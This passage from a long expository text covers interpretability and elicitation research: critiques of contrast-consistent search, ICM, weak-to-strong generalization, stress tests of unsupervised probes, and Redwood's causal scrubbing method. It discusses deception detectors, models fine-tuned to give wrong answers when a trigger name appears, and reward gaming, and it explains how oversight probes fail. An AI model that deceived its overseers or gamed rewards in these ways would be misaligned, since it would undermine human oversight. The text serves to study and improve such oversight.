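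Farquhar and colleagues mention that the probes could be detecting whether two words match, since "positive" or "negative" appears in Alice's opinion and again in the answer. This is a simpler explanation than the probes having found what Alice believes. The experiment shows that the probes found something other than the right answer, but not that the model represents a belief of Alice's. The instruction that everyone copies her could also have led the model to make her answer prominent.

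### An opinion the model has to work out

In a third experiment, Farquhar and colleagues asked for the topic of a short text and gave three worked examples, but never stated Alice's answer to the question. In the modified version of the prompt, Alice answered correctly about an album but wrongly about two companies, and the text included the explanation that she dislikes capitalism and avoids saying "company". Half of the test texts were about companies. A probe that followed Alice would be wrong about companies and right about everything else, so its overall accuracy would be about the same as guessing. They therefore scored the two kinds of text separately, and used only the other topics to decide which of the probe's two groups meant "yes".

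Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla matched the answers of Alice, a character in the prompts, and misclassified texts about companies, though they did well on other topics. The probes differed only in their random initialization. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answers.

This experiment is the most interesting because no single word in the prompt gives the probe Alice's answer, but it is also the least robust. T5-FLAN-XXL gave the right answers whether or not the prompt mentioned Alice's dislike of companies. On T5-11B, the probes had mostly learned to tell companies from other topics, even with the ordinary prompt. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result on three other models, because CCS kept getting the right answers.

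| Change to the prompt | Chinchilla-70B | T5-11B | T5-FLAN-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Probes find the words, except that PCA and k-means still find the right topics | Similar for reviews and passages, near chance for topics | More resistant, but some CCS probes find the words |
| Stated opinion | One mention is enough to mislead the probes | One mention is enough | Needs about five mentions |
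| Implied opinion | Almost half of CCS probes follow Alice | Probes detect companies with either prompt | No effect on accuracy |

Farquhar and colleagues suspect that instruction training makes T5-FLAN-XXL more robust. If so, CCS may do better on models trained to answer questions than on models trained only to predict text. A strong enough distraction could still mislead it, as the repeated opinions did.

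### Ordinary changes of wording

The fourth experiment added no distraction. It used three prompts that a researcher might reasonably choose, along with TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models tend to repeat common misconceptions. The first prompt asked only whether an answer was true or false. The second began with an instruction to read the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third gave the same instruction to a "Professor Smith".

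On Chinchilla, accuracy was poor with the plain prompt and better with the other two, especially for PCA and k-means. The effect was less consistent on T5-FLAN-XXL, and T5-11B was mostly near chance with every prompt. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions shouldn't matter if the probes detect knowledge. But an instruction to research each answer carefully may change what the model computes as it reads, and CCS can only find a judgment that the model has made. They make a stronger practical point, which is that a researcher without labels has no principled way to choose between the prompts, and the plainest one did worst on Chinchilla.

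Finally, the team compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. If two methods were each right 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of questions. In every case, CCS and PCA agreed more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. Some extra agreement is expected, since any two methods tend to fail on the same hard questions. Even so, the result fits Emmons's argument that the consistency rule adds little.

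### A model's knowledge and a character's beliefs

A language model can better continue a story about someone who thinks the earth is flat if it represents both that the earth is round and that this character would deny it. Farquhar and colleagues call this simulating a character's beliefs. The character need not appear in the prompt, and might be a typical member of the public, a religious believer or a scientist.

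A character's beliefs can be as consistent as knowledge. If the flat-earther rates "the earth is flat" as true, they will rate its negation as false. Adding more rules of logic, such as those for "and" and "or", would exclude random words and some other crude distractions, but not the beliefs of a character who reasons well. In the example of the diamond in the vault, a human watching the camera consistently believes that the diamond is safe. A probe for that belief would have a low loss, and it would give the right answer whenever the camera can be trusted.

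The model's *own* knowledge is harder to define. Farquhar and colleagues use the word loosely, for whatever in the model's weights lets it make consistently successful predictions. That meaning is clear enough when a model gives a false answer but can use the true one elsewhere, but less clear for a model like Chinchilla, which has learned only to continue text and may have no point of view apart from those of the writers it imitates. One suggestion, from the Google DeepMind talk on this work, is to look for differences in how a network represents its own knowledge and a character's beliefs, perhaps with mechanistic interpretability. If such differences exist, researchers could search for them instead of for consistency.

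### Were the prompts too artificial?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their first experiment, which adds "banana" after half the questions, is drastic. Nobody checking a model for deception would do this deliberately. Roger's single probe worked across several ordinary data sets without such distractions, which is good evidence that CCS doesn't always find something irrelevant.

Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed even without an inserted distraction, on simple factual sentences and their negations. Real data can also contain patterns that researchers haven't noticed. In the artificial experiments, the researchers could see the failure because they knew both the right answers and the distracting feature. On questions that people can't answer, a probe that had found the wrong feature would produce the same low loss and confident answers as one that had found the truth.

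### Choosing among the candidates

Burns had argued in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that the truth-like features would be few enough to examine one by one. The experiments with added words are compatible with this. After the team added "Banana" and "Shed", projections of Chinchilla's activations still separated good reviews from bad ones somewhat, though less prominently than they separated the two words. The activations still contained a truth feature, but an unsupervised method would no longer find it first.

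Repeating the search can produce a list of candidates, as Roger did with 20 probes. Schouten and Bloem (2025) turned CCS into an eigenproblem, a standard matrix calculation with exact solutions, and reached similar accuracy. It doesn't depend on a random starting point and gives a set of directions, each with a number attached, which should make the candidates easier to list.

Choosing between the candidates can take very little information. Three yes-or-no facts are enough to pick one candidate out of eight, if each fact rules out half of those remaining. But the facts have to come from questions where the candidates disagree and somebody knows the right answer. Researchers can easily find questions that separate truth from "banana", but to separate truth from what well-informed people believe, they need questions that well-informed people get wrong, and they lack labels for those. Burns's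 idea of using questions on which people have no opinion avoids this problem, but it would not separate the model's knowledge from the beliefs of a non-human character that the model simulates.

### Removing the distraction

Laurito and colleagues tried to repair the normalisation. They average the activations of the two halves of each pair, cluster the pairs by these averages, and normalise the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each cluster. In the earlier example, this puts the "banana" pairs in one cluster and the "shed" pairs in another. Every "Yes" text in the "banana" cluster has the value 1 and every "No" text has −1, so subtracting the averages leaves zero, which removes the distraction. The difference between true and false texts should remain, because each cluster still contains some questions whose answer is yes and some whose answer is no.

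| Method, on reviews with random words | Ordinary normalisation | Normalisation by cluster |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 51% | 81% |
| CCS | 53% | 77% |

These results are for Mistral-7B, and the repair also helped on five other models. The improvement is large, but the repaired probe still scores well below the 94% of the probe trained with labels. The researchers used the clusters only in training and tested the probes with ordinary normalisation, so the gain doesn't depend on sorting the test questions into clusters.

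The repair works only if the clusters don't match the answers. Both halves of a pair contain the same review, so their average keeps information about that review, and the most obvious clusters could be good reviews and bad reviews. Every "positive" text in the good-review cluster would then be true and every "negative" text false, so subtracting the averages would remove truth along with everything else. This evidently didn't happen often with the random words, but it would be hard to notice without labels.

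Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address simulated knowledge. A distraction like "banana" has nothing to do with the answer, so clustering by it leaves both answers in each cluster. The beliefs of a well-informed character match the truth on most questions, so there may be no way to cluster the pairs that removes the character's beliefs and keeps the truth. Later methods have not solved the wider problem either. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found no method that reliably handled all three of their realistic tests.

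## What researchers did after the criticism of contrast-consistent search

Google DeepMind's critique of CCS appeared on 15 December 2023, and its authors explained publicly why they had lost faith in the method. Collin Burns, who led the original research, had moved to another project months earlier. In 2025 he returned to unsupervised methods, working with one of the first critics of CCS.

### What the critics concluded

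*Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* concludes that existing unsupervised methods are not good enough to find what a model knows, and offers its distractor experiments as sanity checks for future methods. Farquhar and colleagues also hypothesize that later methods will confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of a character it simulates.

An online discussion of the paper included the results of a poll of five of its six authors. They were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to help directly with any alignment strategy, but only 70% confident that the same was true of unsupervised consistency methods in general.

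Vikrant Varma, one of the authors, said in his 2024 talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that the team had been "initially pretty optimistic" and had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector that compared a CCS probe's answers with the model's own claims. After the experiments, the team returned to its pre-CCS view that a full solution to eliciting latent knowledge is somewhere between very difficult and nearly impossible, and that a partial one is hard but possible. They thought the results removed the encouragement CCS had given them, but did not see them as new evidence that the problem is hopeless.

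They also admitted that one experiment had failed. They had written statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, hoping to show that CCS would find those beliefs, but the probes were mostly inconsistent and inaccurate. Most of the authors were still 90–95% confident that CCS can find the beliefs of other entities, and one was 75% confident. The failed experiment leaves a gap in their evidence, because their pessimism about future methods rests largely on simulated beliefs and much less on words like "banana".

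One reader objected that a model like Chinchilla has only learned to imitate human writers, so it has no secret knowledge of its own to find. If that is right, failures on Chinchilla reveal little about a model further trained to act as an assistant.

Another reader doubted that models represent combinations of features along separate directions, as the explanation of the "banana" result requires. If models did this for every pair of features, a probe trained with labels on texts ending in "banana" might fail on texts ending in "shed", and in his experience such failures were not typical. The critics replied that they did not claim models always do this. They said representing combinations this way may be especially useful when a statement is followed by "yes" or "no". A probe would normally learn the simpler feature because it is more prominent, but CCS removes that feature by normalising.

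The critique probably most affected people who had not yet started working on CCS. One commenter knew dozens of people who had wanted to work on it or something similar in the previous year or two. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them chose another subject.

### Burns and weak-to-strong generalization

On 9 December 2023, Burns (2023) gave a talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, previewing the first paper from OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had formed in July. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) followed on 14 December, one day before the critique of CCS, so the published critique cannot have caused Burns's change of course. He may well have known the main objections, because he had discussed drafts of the critique with the critics, and Emmons had argued in May that the consistency rule added little. But in the talk he gave a different reason, which was that researchers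 can't yet test alignment methods on superhuman models and so need experiments today that resemble the future problem.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested a small model supervising a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superhuman system. The researchers first trained a model at about the level of GPT-2 on correct labels, and it reached a little over 60% accuracy on one typical task. They then trained GPT-4 on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. GPT-4 did significantly better than the small model, though clearly worse than when it trained on correct labels. The same pattern appeared across 22 language tasks.

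The gap narrowed when the loss included a term that rewards the large model for confident predictions, even ones that contradict its supervisor. In some cases, a supervisor with 60% accuracy then produced a model with over 80% accuracy. The method worked less well for reward modelling (predicting which of two responses people would prefer), which matters more for training assistants.

Weak-to-strong generalization keeps the goal of getting a model to use what it knows, but trains it on unreliable labels instead of none. It also has a version of the problem with simulated characters, because the model may learn to imitate its supervisor's errors. Burns warned that future models will probably be very good at imitating people, including their errors, whereas GPT-4 had little practice at imitating GPT-2. The experiments may therefore understate the difficulty.

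Burns's biography for a later talk, *Weak to Strong Generalization* by Burns and Izmailov (2024), still listed unsupervised methods for making language models honest among his research interests.

### Other routes to the same goal

At Google DeepMind, Varma later published work on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. He had suggested in his talk that interpretability might show structural differences between truth and other consistent features, so this work was partly a new approach to telling them apart. He and Farquhar also worked on MONA, a training method meant to stop agents from gaming their rewards over many steps.

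The critics had wanted better test beds for methods that elicit latent knowledge, and researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, were building one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2024), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Since these models answer normally in other contexts, researchers know both the truth and the falsehood the model will output. Linear probes, especially those on the middle layers, usually tracked the right answer even when the output was wrong. This setup is much closer to the situation CCS was meant for than a prompt full of absurd answers, although a model with a planted quirk may be easier to probe than one that learned to deceive during ordinary training.

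Many researchers went back to training probes on labeled data. The DeepMind critics thought these supervised probes were a good place to start, except in the worst cases. Researchers train a probe on questions people can answer and hope for easy-to-hard generalization, meaning that the probe also works on harder questions. In 2025, Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on simple statements could also judge answers to harder multiple-choice questions. But the earlier trouble with negated statements shows that a supervised probe can also learn something narrower than truth. Anthropic uses linear probes commercially in its filters for harmful content, a task where people can supply the right answers.

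Some researchers still use CCS as a measurement tool. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) apply it to pairs of harmful and safe statements, each followed by "Yes" or "No". They test whether the probe's outputs stay consistent when a statement is reversed, and say explicitly that they aren't trying to make the probe more accurate.

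One of their two measures, the Contradiction Index, multiplies the probe's outputs for the two "Yes" texts, does the same for the two "No" texts, and adds the results. Suppose the probe gives the safe statement 0.92 with "Yes" and 0.08 with "No", and the harmful one 0.14 and 0.86. The index is 0.92 × 0.14 + 0.08 × 0.86, or about 0.20. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything scores 0.5. The other measure, Polar Consistency, is close to zero in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

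In tests of 16 models with up to nine billion parameters, the larger ones separated the statements more accurately and instruction-trained models gave steadier results. In models that separated the statements well, replacing "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" made the scores worse, so the probes were responding to the negation. These results don't answer the old objection, because a model that represents which statements people consider acceptable would do just as well as one that represents which are true.

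### Searching for labels that predict each other

The most direct successor to CCS is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues developed mainly at Anthropic and presented in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025). Burns co-wrote the paper, as did Fabien Roger, who had criticised CCS in 2023.

ICM doesn't read activations. It searches for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another. To score a set of labels *D*, it hides each label in turn, shows the model the other labelled examples, and asks how probable the hidden label is. The score is

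U(D) = α × (sum of the logarithms of those probabilities) − (number of contradictions),

where α is usually 50 at the start. Labels that follow a single idea the model recognises, such as correct arithmetic, predict each other well. Labels with no pattern don't.

The search runs as follows:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, preferring ones with a logical connection to those already labelled, and give it the label the model finds most probable.
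3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and keep the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat, returning to old labels as well as adding new ones, then fine-tune the model on the result.

Occasionally accepting a worse score keeps the search from getting stuck with its early mistakes. The separate repair in step 3 is necessary because the formula gives contradictions so little weight. With α at 50, reducing one label's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the score by 29 points, while a contradictory pair lowers it by only two, one for each direction. Consistency, the central idea of CCS, mostly serves in ICM to prevent useless solutions such as calling everything true.

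| Accuracy | CCS | ICM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca) | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Which blog post a man wrote | not tested | 79.7% | 80.5% |

These results are for Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The labels are the correct answers except for Alpaca, where one human annotator labeled each example. The blog task is the closest to Burns's original goal, because people were only 60% accurate at it.

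Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM should fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun but didn't tell the model this rule, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM can only find ideas already prominent in the model.

They then used ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, and compared the assistant with one trained from production-quality human labels. The two had similar average scores, though the judge was another Anthropic reward model. The ICM version was better at chat and safety and worse at mathematics and coding. In tests of the reward models themselves, with 5,000 training pairs each, ICM slightly beat human labels on Claude 3.5 Haiku but lost to them on the stronger Sonnet. This is the opposite of the hoped-for pattern, since ICM was designed for superhuman models. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to beat human labels once models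 are broadly superhuman at the tasks.

### How much of the gain came from the new idea

Most of CCS's accuracy had turned out to come from contrast pairs, and a similar finding soon followed for ICM. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing models a few examples with random labels closed 53–93% of the performance gap between giving no examples and giving many correctly labelled ones, presumably because the examples conveyed what kind of task it was. Bootstrapping, which feeds the model's own predictions back as examples and corrects contradictions between them, closed 83–100% of the gap. It never calculates how well the labels predict each other, although it may improve that indirectly.

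They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the published code and settings that ICM's inventors confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require correct labels to locate it.

The TruthfulQA result has a separate problem, which is that the consistency rule relied on information available only from the answer key. For a question about the biggest European city that is not a seat of national government, the data include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as wrong answers. The rule required all four to have the same label, so a model that recognises London as wrong automatically gets the other three right. In a separate test on GSM8K and Alpaca, Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000. Training on correct labels improved by about ten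 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly stayed level or collapsed.

This weakens the claim by Wen and colleagues that mutual predictability solves the problem Farquhar's team had identified. A consistent flat-earther's answers predict each other very well even when they are false. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical account, equates the coherence of a set of labels with how short their description is, given what the pretrained model already predicts. Preferring short descriptions is a good guard against overfitting, but it doesn't rule out labels that follow a simple rule other than truth, such as "whatever the professor says." ICM can still be useful, and Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei have since applied it to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*.

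### Three harder tests

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), by Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, again including Roger, tested whether newer methods still had the old weakness. They compared CCS, PCA, prompting, bootstrapping and a probe trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used bootstrapping instead of ICM, which is much slower, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM.

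**Features more prominent than truth.** The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a mathematics problem and added that a professor had endorsed one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the researchers instead added odd punctuation to one solution, and less than two when they changed its tense. This suggests that the loss depends on how prominent the feature is to the model.

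They also used real political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method, including the probe trained on easy labels, still gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. With comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness. These failures occurred without any strange words being inserted. Normalising by cluster, which had helped against random words, made no appreciable difference against the professor's endorsement.

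Someone looking for rare misbehaviour will have mostly harmless examples to train on. CCS should do worse on such unbalanced data because of its normalisation, and worst when every claim in the data has the same answer. On mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did get significantly worse when every training solution was correct. But when every solution was incorrect, they did as well as with balanced data or better, which the normalisation argument can't explain.

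A more realistic test used sequences of ten computer commands, and some sequences downloaded and ran malware. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence gets a higher score than a randomly chosen malicious one, so 0.5 is chance. When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, no method that used it exceeded 0.75. The probe trained on statements about numbers reached 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Even the 0.87 is hard to interpret, because more than half of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones contained commands written by a weaker model, so a probe could have raised its AUROC by detecting that model's commands.

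**Questions without a definite answer.** The last test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions. A good method should be confident about the mathematics and give the opinions middling scores. Canavan and colleagues measured how much of the total variance in scores came from variation among the mathematics answers:

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G and P are the scores for mathematics and politics, and μ_G and μ_P are their averages. If the averages are equal and the mathematics scores have four times the variance of the political ones, the result is 2/(2 + 0.5), or 80%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

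Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics questions. CCS had partly learned to tell mathematics from politics, and bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as true. The researchers concede that mixing two such different kinds of question is artificial, but an overseer who saw only the bootstrapped scores could not have known that half the questions were matters of opinion.

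### Two attempted remedies

Burns had hoped that researchers could list a few truth-like features and choose among them. Canavan and colleagues tried something similar. They combined the scores of 128 or 256 candidate probes, either random or from PCA, giving more weight to those that did well on the easy statements about numbers. In another version, they counted each probe positively if it agreed with the group so far and negatively otherwise. They also trained single probes on a mixture of the CCS loss and the easy labels, hoping that the unlabelled data would supply the candidates and the labels would rule out the wrong ones.

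Both ideas helped in some cases. Combined PCA probes were the only methods to classify political statements by accuracy rather than political leaning. However, they failed to separate explicitness from toxicity, and no combination was reliable across all three challenges. The easy labels can exclude a feature only if it gives wrong answers on easy questions, and political leaning does not indicate which of two numbers is larger.

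The study did not include fine-tuning, weak-to-strong methods or models that deliberately resist the probe. It still shows that the known flaw in CCS also affects some methods that use labels.

### Whether CCS deserved to be dropped

An irrelevant word at the end of a review could displace knowledge as what the probe found, which would have been unlikely if a low CCS loss picked out knowledge. Poor execution doesn't convincingly explain the failure either, because different teams found problems on different models and the theorems don't depend on how well anybody ran the experiments. Probes train quickly, so more experiments would have been easy to run, but researchers had little left to gain from them because PCA did nearly as well without the consistency rule and probes with labels did better. The evidence available at the end of 2023 already amounted to a negative result for CCS as a way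 of identifying knowledge, and ICM's much higher accuracy later removed most of the remaining reason to use CCS for finding answers.

The case for dropping unsupervised elicitation is weaker. The theorems concern only the loss function used in contrast-consistent search, and a promising direction could easily have produced one bad loss function first. The argument about simulated characters applies more broadly, but in 2023 the experimental evidence for it was mixed. The stress tests of 2026 are stronger evidence because several kinds of method failed on ordinary data. Better execution might still change the results, since the models were fairly small and nobody ran ICM itself on the tests. The effort of running more experiments of this kind would be small compared with the harm of trusting a method that fails unnoticed in use. No alternative makes the direction obsolete either. Labels on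 easy questions did not solve the same tests, and in weak-to-strong training the strong model can learn to imitate its weak supervisor's errors.

It was therefore reasonable for Burns and Roger to continue and for the DeepMind researchers to prefer other work. The DeepMind researchers estimated that the direction they left had perhaps a 30% chance of being directly useful.

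## How causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a neural network

CCS looked for one property in a model's activations without explaining how the model computed it. By 2022, researchers in mechanistic interpretability had published several explanations of how networks perform particular tasks, but each came with its own improvised checks, so nobody could compare the quality of explanations across networks.

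*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes how two teams checked their explanations. One team thought that certain components let language models learn from examples earlier in a prompt. It offered six lines of evidence, including when the components form in training and whether the mechanism is plausible. Another team believed it had found where GPT-2 stores facts, and showed that changing the activations there made the model behave as though a different fact were true. Both checks were reasonable, but there was no common scale for comparing them. To judge either explanation, a reader had to understand the network in depth and trust their own judgement.

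Chan and colleagues wanted a test closer to property-based testing in software, where a programmer states a rule that a program should always obey and a computer generates many inputs to look for violations. A researcher would state an explanation precisely, and a fixed procedure would determine which changes to make to the network and return a score. Researchers could then run the test repeatedly while developing the explanation. Redwood Research's interpretability team described such a procedure in *Causal Scrubbing* in December 2022.

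Researchers didn't settle on this test or any other. The 2024 survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator* found that most interpretability studies still used improvised evaluations with no shared theory. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied formal statistical tests to several published circuits, sets of components and connections that supposedly carry out a task. For two of them, removing 20% of the connections made little difference, so the original checks had probably failed to exclude some unnecessary parts.

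### Writing the explanation down

Causal scrubbing needs a hypothesis in three parts, which Redwood writes as (G, I, c):

- **G** is a graph of the network's actual computation, including the calculation of the loss. Each node is a step, and an edge from one node to another means that the second step uses the result of the first. Researchers can merge or split steps as long as the graph gives the same output as the network on every input in the data.
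- **I**, the interpretation, is a much simpler graph whose nodes have values a person can understand, such as "the first number is above 3".
- **c** maps each node of I to its own node in G. Every edge in I must have a matching edge in G.

If c maps a simple value to a part of the network, the researcher is claiming that this part's activation represents that value. The researcher is also claiming that any part of G left out of the mapping doesn't matter for the behaviour in question.

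The mapping doesn't specify how an activation encodes a value. The test checks only whether two inputs with the same value in I can exchange activations at the matching part of G without harming the network's performance. Chan and colleagues thought this was enough to test most of the explanations they cared about, but they knew it would not catch every wrong explanation.

### The procedure

The algorithm works backwards from the output:

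1. Pick a random input from the data as the reference and note its correct label.
2. Start at the output node. For each part that feeds into it and matters under the hypothesis, pick another random input that gives the same value as the reference at the matching node of I.
3. Continue backwards from each of those parts. The input picked for a part becomes the reference for whatever feeds into it.
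4. For parts that don't matter under the hypothesis, use their activations on an input picked entirely at random. Irrelevant parts that feed into the same node share one random input.
5. Once every branch has reached the inputs, run the network forwards with this mixture of activations and measure the loss against the label from step 1.
6. Repeat with many references and average the losses.

An activation often feeds into several later parts of the network, and it may matter for only some of them. The algorithm therefore treats the network as a tree, with a separate copy of each part for every path to the output. Different copies can process different inputs, so a single scrubbed run may use dozens of inputs.

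The shared random input in step 4 is a compromise. If each irrelevant part had its own random input, the result would depend on how finely the researcher had divided the graph into nodes, for example whether a layer was one node or eight.

Chan and colleagues compare a hypothesis to a blacklist of interventions. In each run, the algorithm makes as many swaps as the hypothesis allows. They show that this produces the most random mixture of inputs that still gives each node of I the combinations of values it would receive in ordinary use. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so it has more chances to fail. At the other extreme, the hypothesis that "the network outputs the right answer" permits only swaps between inputs with the same label. It passes perfectly if the network is always right, even though it explains nothing.

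### A network small enough to check by hand

Chan and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that receives three numbers and must output whether at least one of the first two is above 3. In a simplified version, part A receives the first number, part B the second and part C the third. Part D combines their activations to give the answer. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents the same for the second, D represents whether either number is above 3, and C doesn't matter.

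With (5, 6, 7) as the reference, the correct answer is yes. One set of random picks might be:

| Part | What the new input must share | Input picked | Number the part receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | One of the first two is above 3, as in (5, 6, 7) | (8, 0, 4) | None directly |
| A | The first is above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (4, 9, 2) | 4 |
| B | The second is not above 3, as in (8, 0, 4) | (1, 2, 6) | 2 |
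| C | Nothing | (3, 7, 1) | 1 |

The scrubbed network combines A's activation for 4, B's for 2 and C's for 1. If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers yes, although it has processed none of the numbers in the reference. The second number has changed from above 3 to below 3, which is allowed because D needs only one of the first two numbers to be above 3.

Suppose each number is above 3 half the time, independently of the others, and the network always gives the right answer a probability of 90%. Its loss is then −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. Scrubbing with the correct hypothesis never changes the answer, so the loss stays the same.

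Under the wrong hypothesis that only the first number matters, B receives a number from a random input. If the first number in the reference is above 3, the answer is yes whatever B receives. If it isn't, the right answer depends on the second number, and the random replacement falls on the wrong side of 3 half the time. The scrubbed network is therefore wrong on 25% of references. Its loss on those is −ln 0.1, or 2.303, and its average loss is 0.75 × 0.105 + 0.25 × 2.303 = 0.655.

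*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on artificial graphs with known correct explanations. It found that the method could recognise true hypotheses and measure how wrong others were, but also had limitations.

### Loss recovered

Redwood turns the scrubbed loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss)

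The baseline is normally the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs, so that each output is scored against the label of a random input. This is the same as scrubbing with the hypothesis that the inputs and outputs are unrelated. If the baseline loss is 0.7, the scrubbed loss 0.3 and the model's own loss 0.2, the fraction of the loss recovered is (0.7 − 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.2) = 80%.

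In the example with three numbers, the right answer is yes for three-quarters of inputs. A shuffled output therefore matches the label with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5%, and the baseline loss is 0.929. The hypothesis that only the first number matters recovers (0.929 − 0.655) / (0.929 − 0.105), or 33%.

Redwood cautions that the percentage isn't a true fraction, because it is negative if scrubbing does more damage than shuffling and exceeds 100% if the swaps improve the predictions. The baseline is also worse than guessing without looking at the input, because a shuffled network stays confident when it is wrong. Someone who ignored the three numbers and always gave "yes" a probability of 75% would have a loss of 0.562, which is better than the 0.655 that counts as recovering a third. Redwood chose this baseline because it wanted to explain why a network makes its particular guesses,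 including the confident ones.

### Why the substitutes come from other inputs

Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation, whereas earlier studies usually set activations to zero or to their average (mean ablation). Chan and colleagues object that both older methods replace the network with a slightly different one.

An activation that is always either 1 or −1 can average zero, a value the later layers never received in training. Training therefore did not determine how those layers respond to zero, and their response might happen to raise the network's predictions. Mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average, would then appear to hurt performance on data where the network tends to guess too high and improve it where the network guesses too low, even if the activation carried no relevant information. Causal scrubbing instead uses the activation's value on another input,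 which is at least a value the network produces.

Ablation can also make an important component look useless. Redwood imagines a network trained with dropout, which randomly sets some activations to zero during training. Such a network may develop a backup component that takes over when the main one outputs zero. Setting the main component to zero would then barely change performance. If researchers instead replace its activation with the one it produces on another input, the backup stays off and the misleading information passes through, so performance drops.

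Mean ablation can show that a component matters, but not what information it carries. Causal scrubbing replaces activations in the important components too. If the explanation is wrong about what a component represents, some replacements will carry the wrong information, and the loss should rise.

### Case study: balanced parentheses

Redwood tried the method on a small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. It had three layers with two attention heads each. For each position in a sequence, an attention head computes a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and the weights are called attention. Redwood numbers layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the last layer.

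The network was trained to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood tested its explanations on random strings, 26% of them balanced, and left out the trickier strings that were in the training data. On the random strings, the network was 99.99% accurate, with a loss of 0.0003.

The team had already worked out an explanation by other means. A string is balanced if it passes two tests:

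- **Count test:** it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Horizon test:** from any position to the end, there are never more opening than closing parentheses.

For example, "())(" passes the count test but fails the horizon test, because nothing closes the final parenthesis. According to the team's explanation, head 0.0 computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end of the string. To pass both tests, that proportion must be exactly 0.5 at the start and no more than 0.5 anywhere else. Other components turn these proportions into yes-or-no results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test to the position where the network gives its answer, and head 2.1 does the same for the horizon test.

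| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% |
| 1a. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% |
| 1b. As 1a, but the count test also requires the string to start with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| 2a. As 1b, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 relying on head 0.0 at the first parenthesis | 0.55 | 88% |
| 2b. As 2a, with head 0.0 encoding the proportion along a single direction | 0.53 | 88% |
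| 3a. As 1b, with head 2.1 combining a separate check at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
| 3b. As 3a, with an adjusted proportion | 0.68 | 84% |
| 3c. As 3a, specifying which components supply each check | 0.69 | 84% |
| 3d. As 3a, treating some of the input to head 2.1 as irrelevant | 0.81 | 81% |
| 4. Hypotheses 2b and 3b together | 1.22 | 72% |

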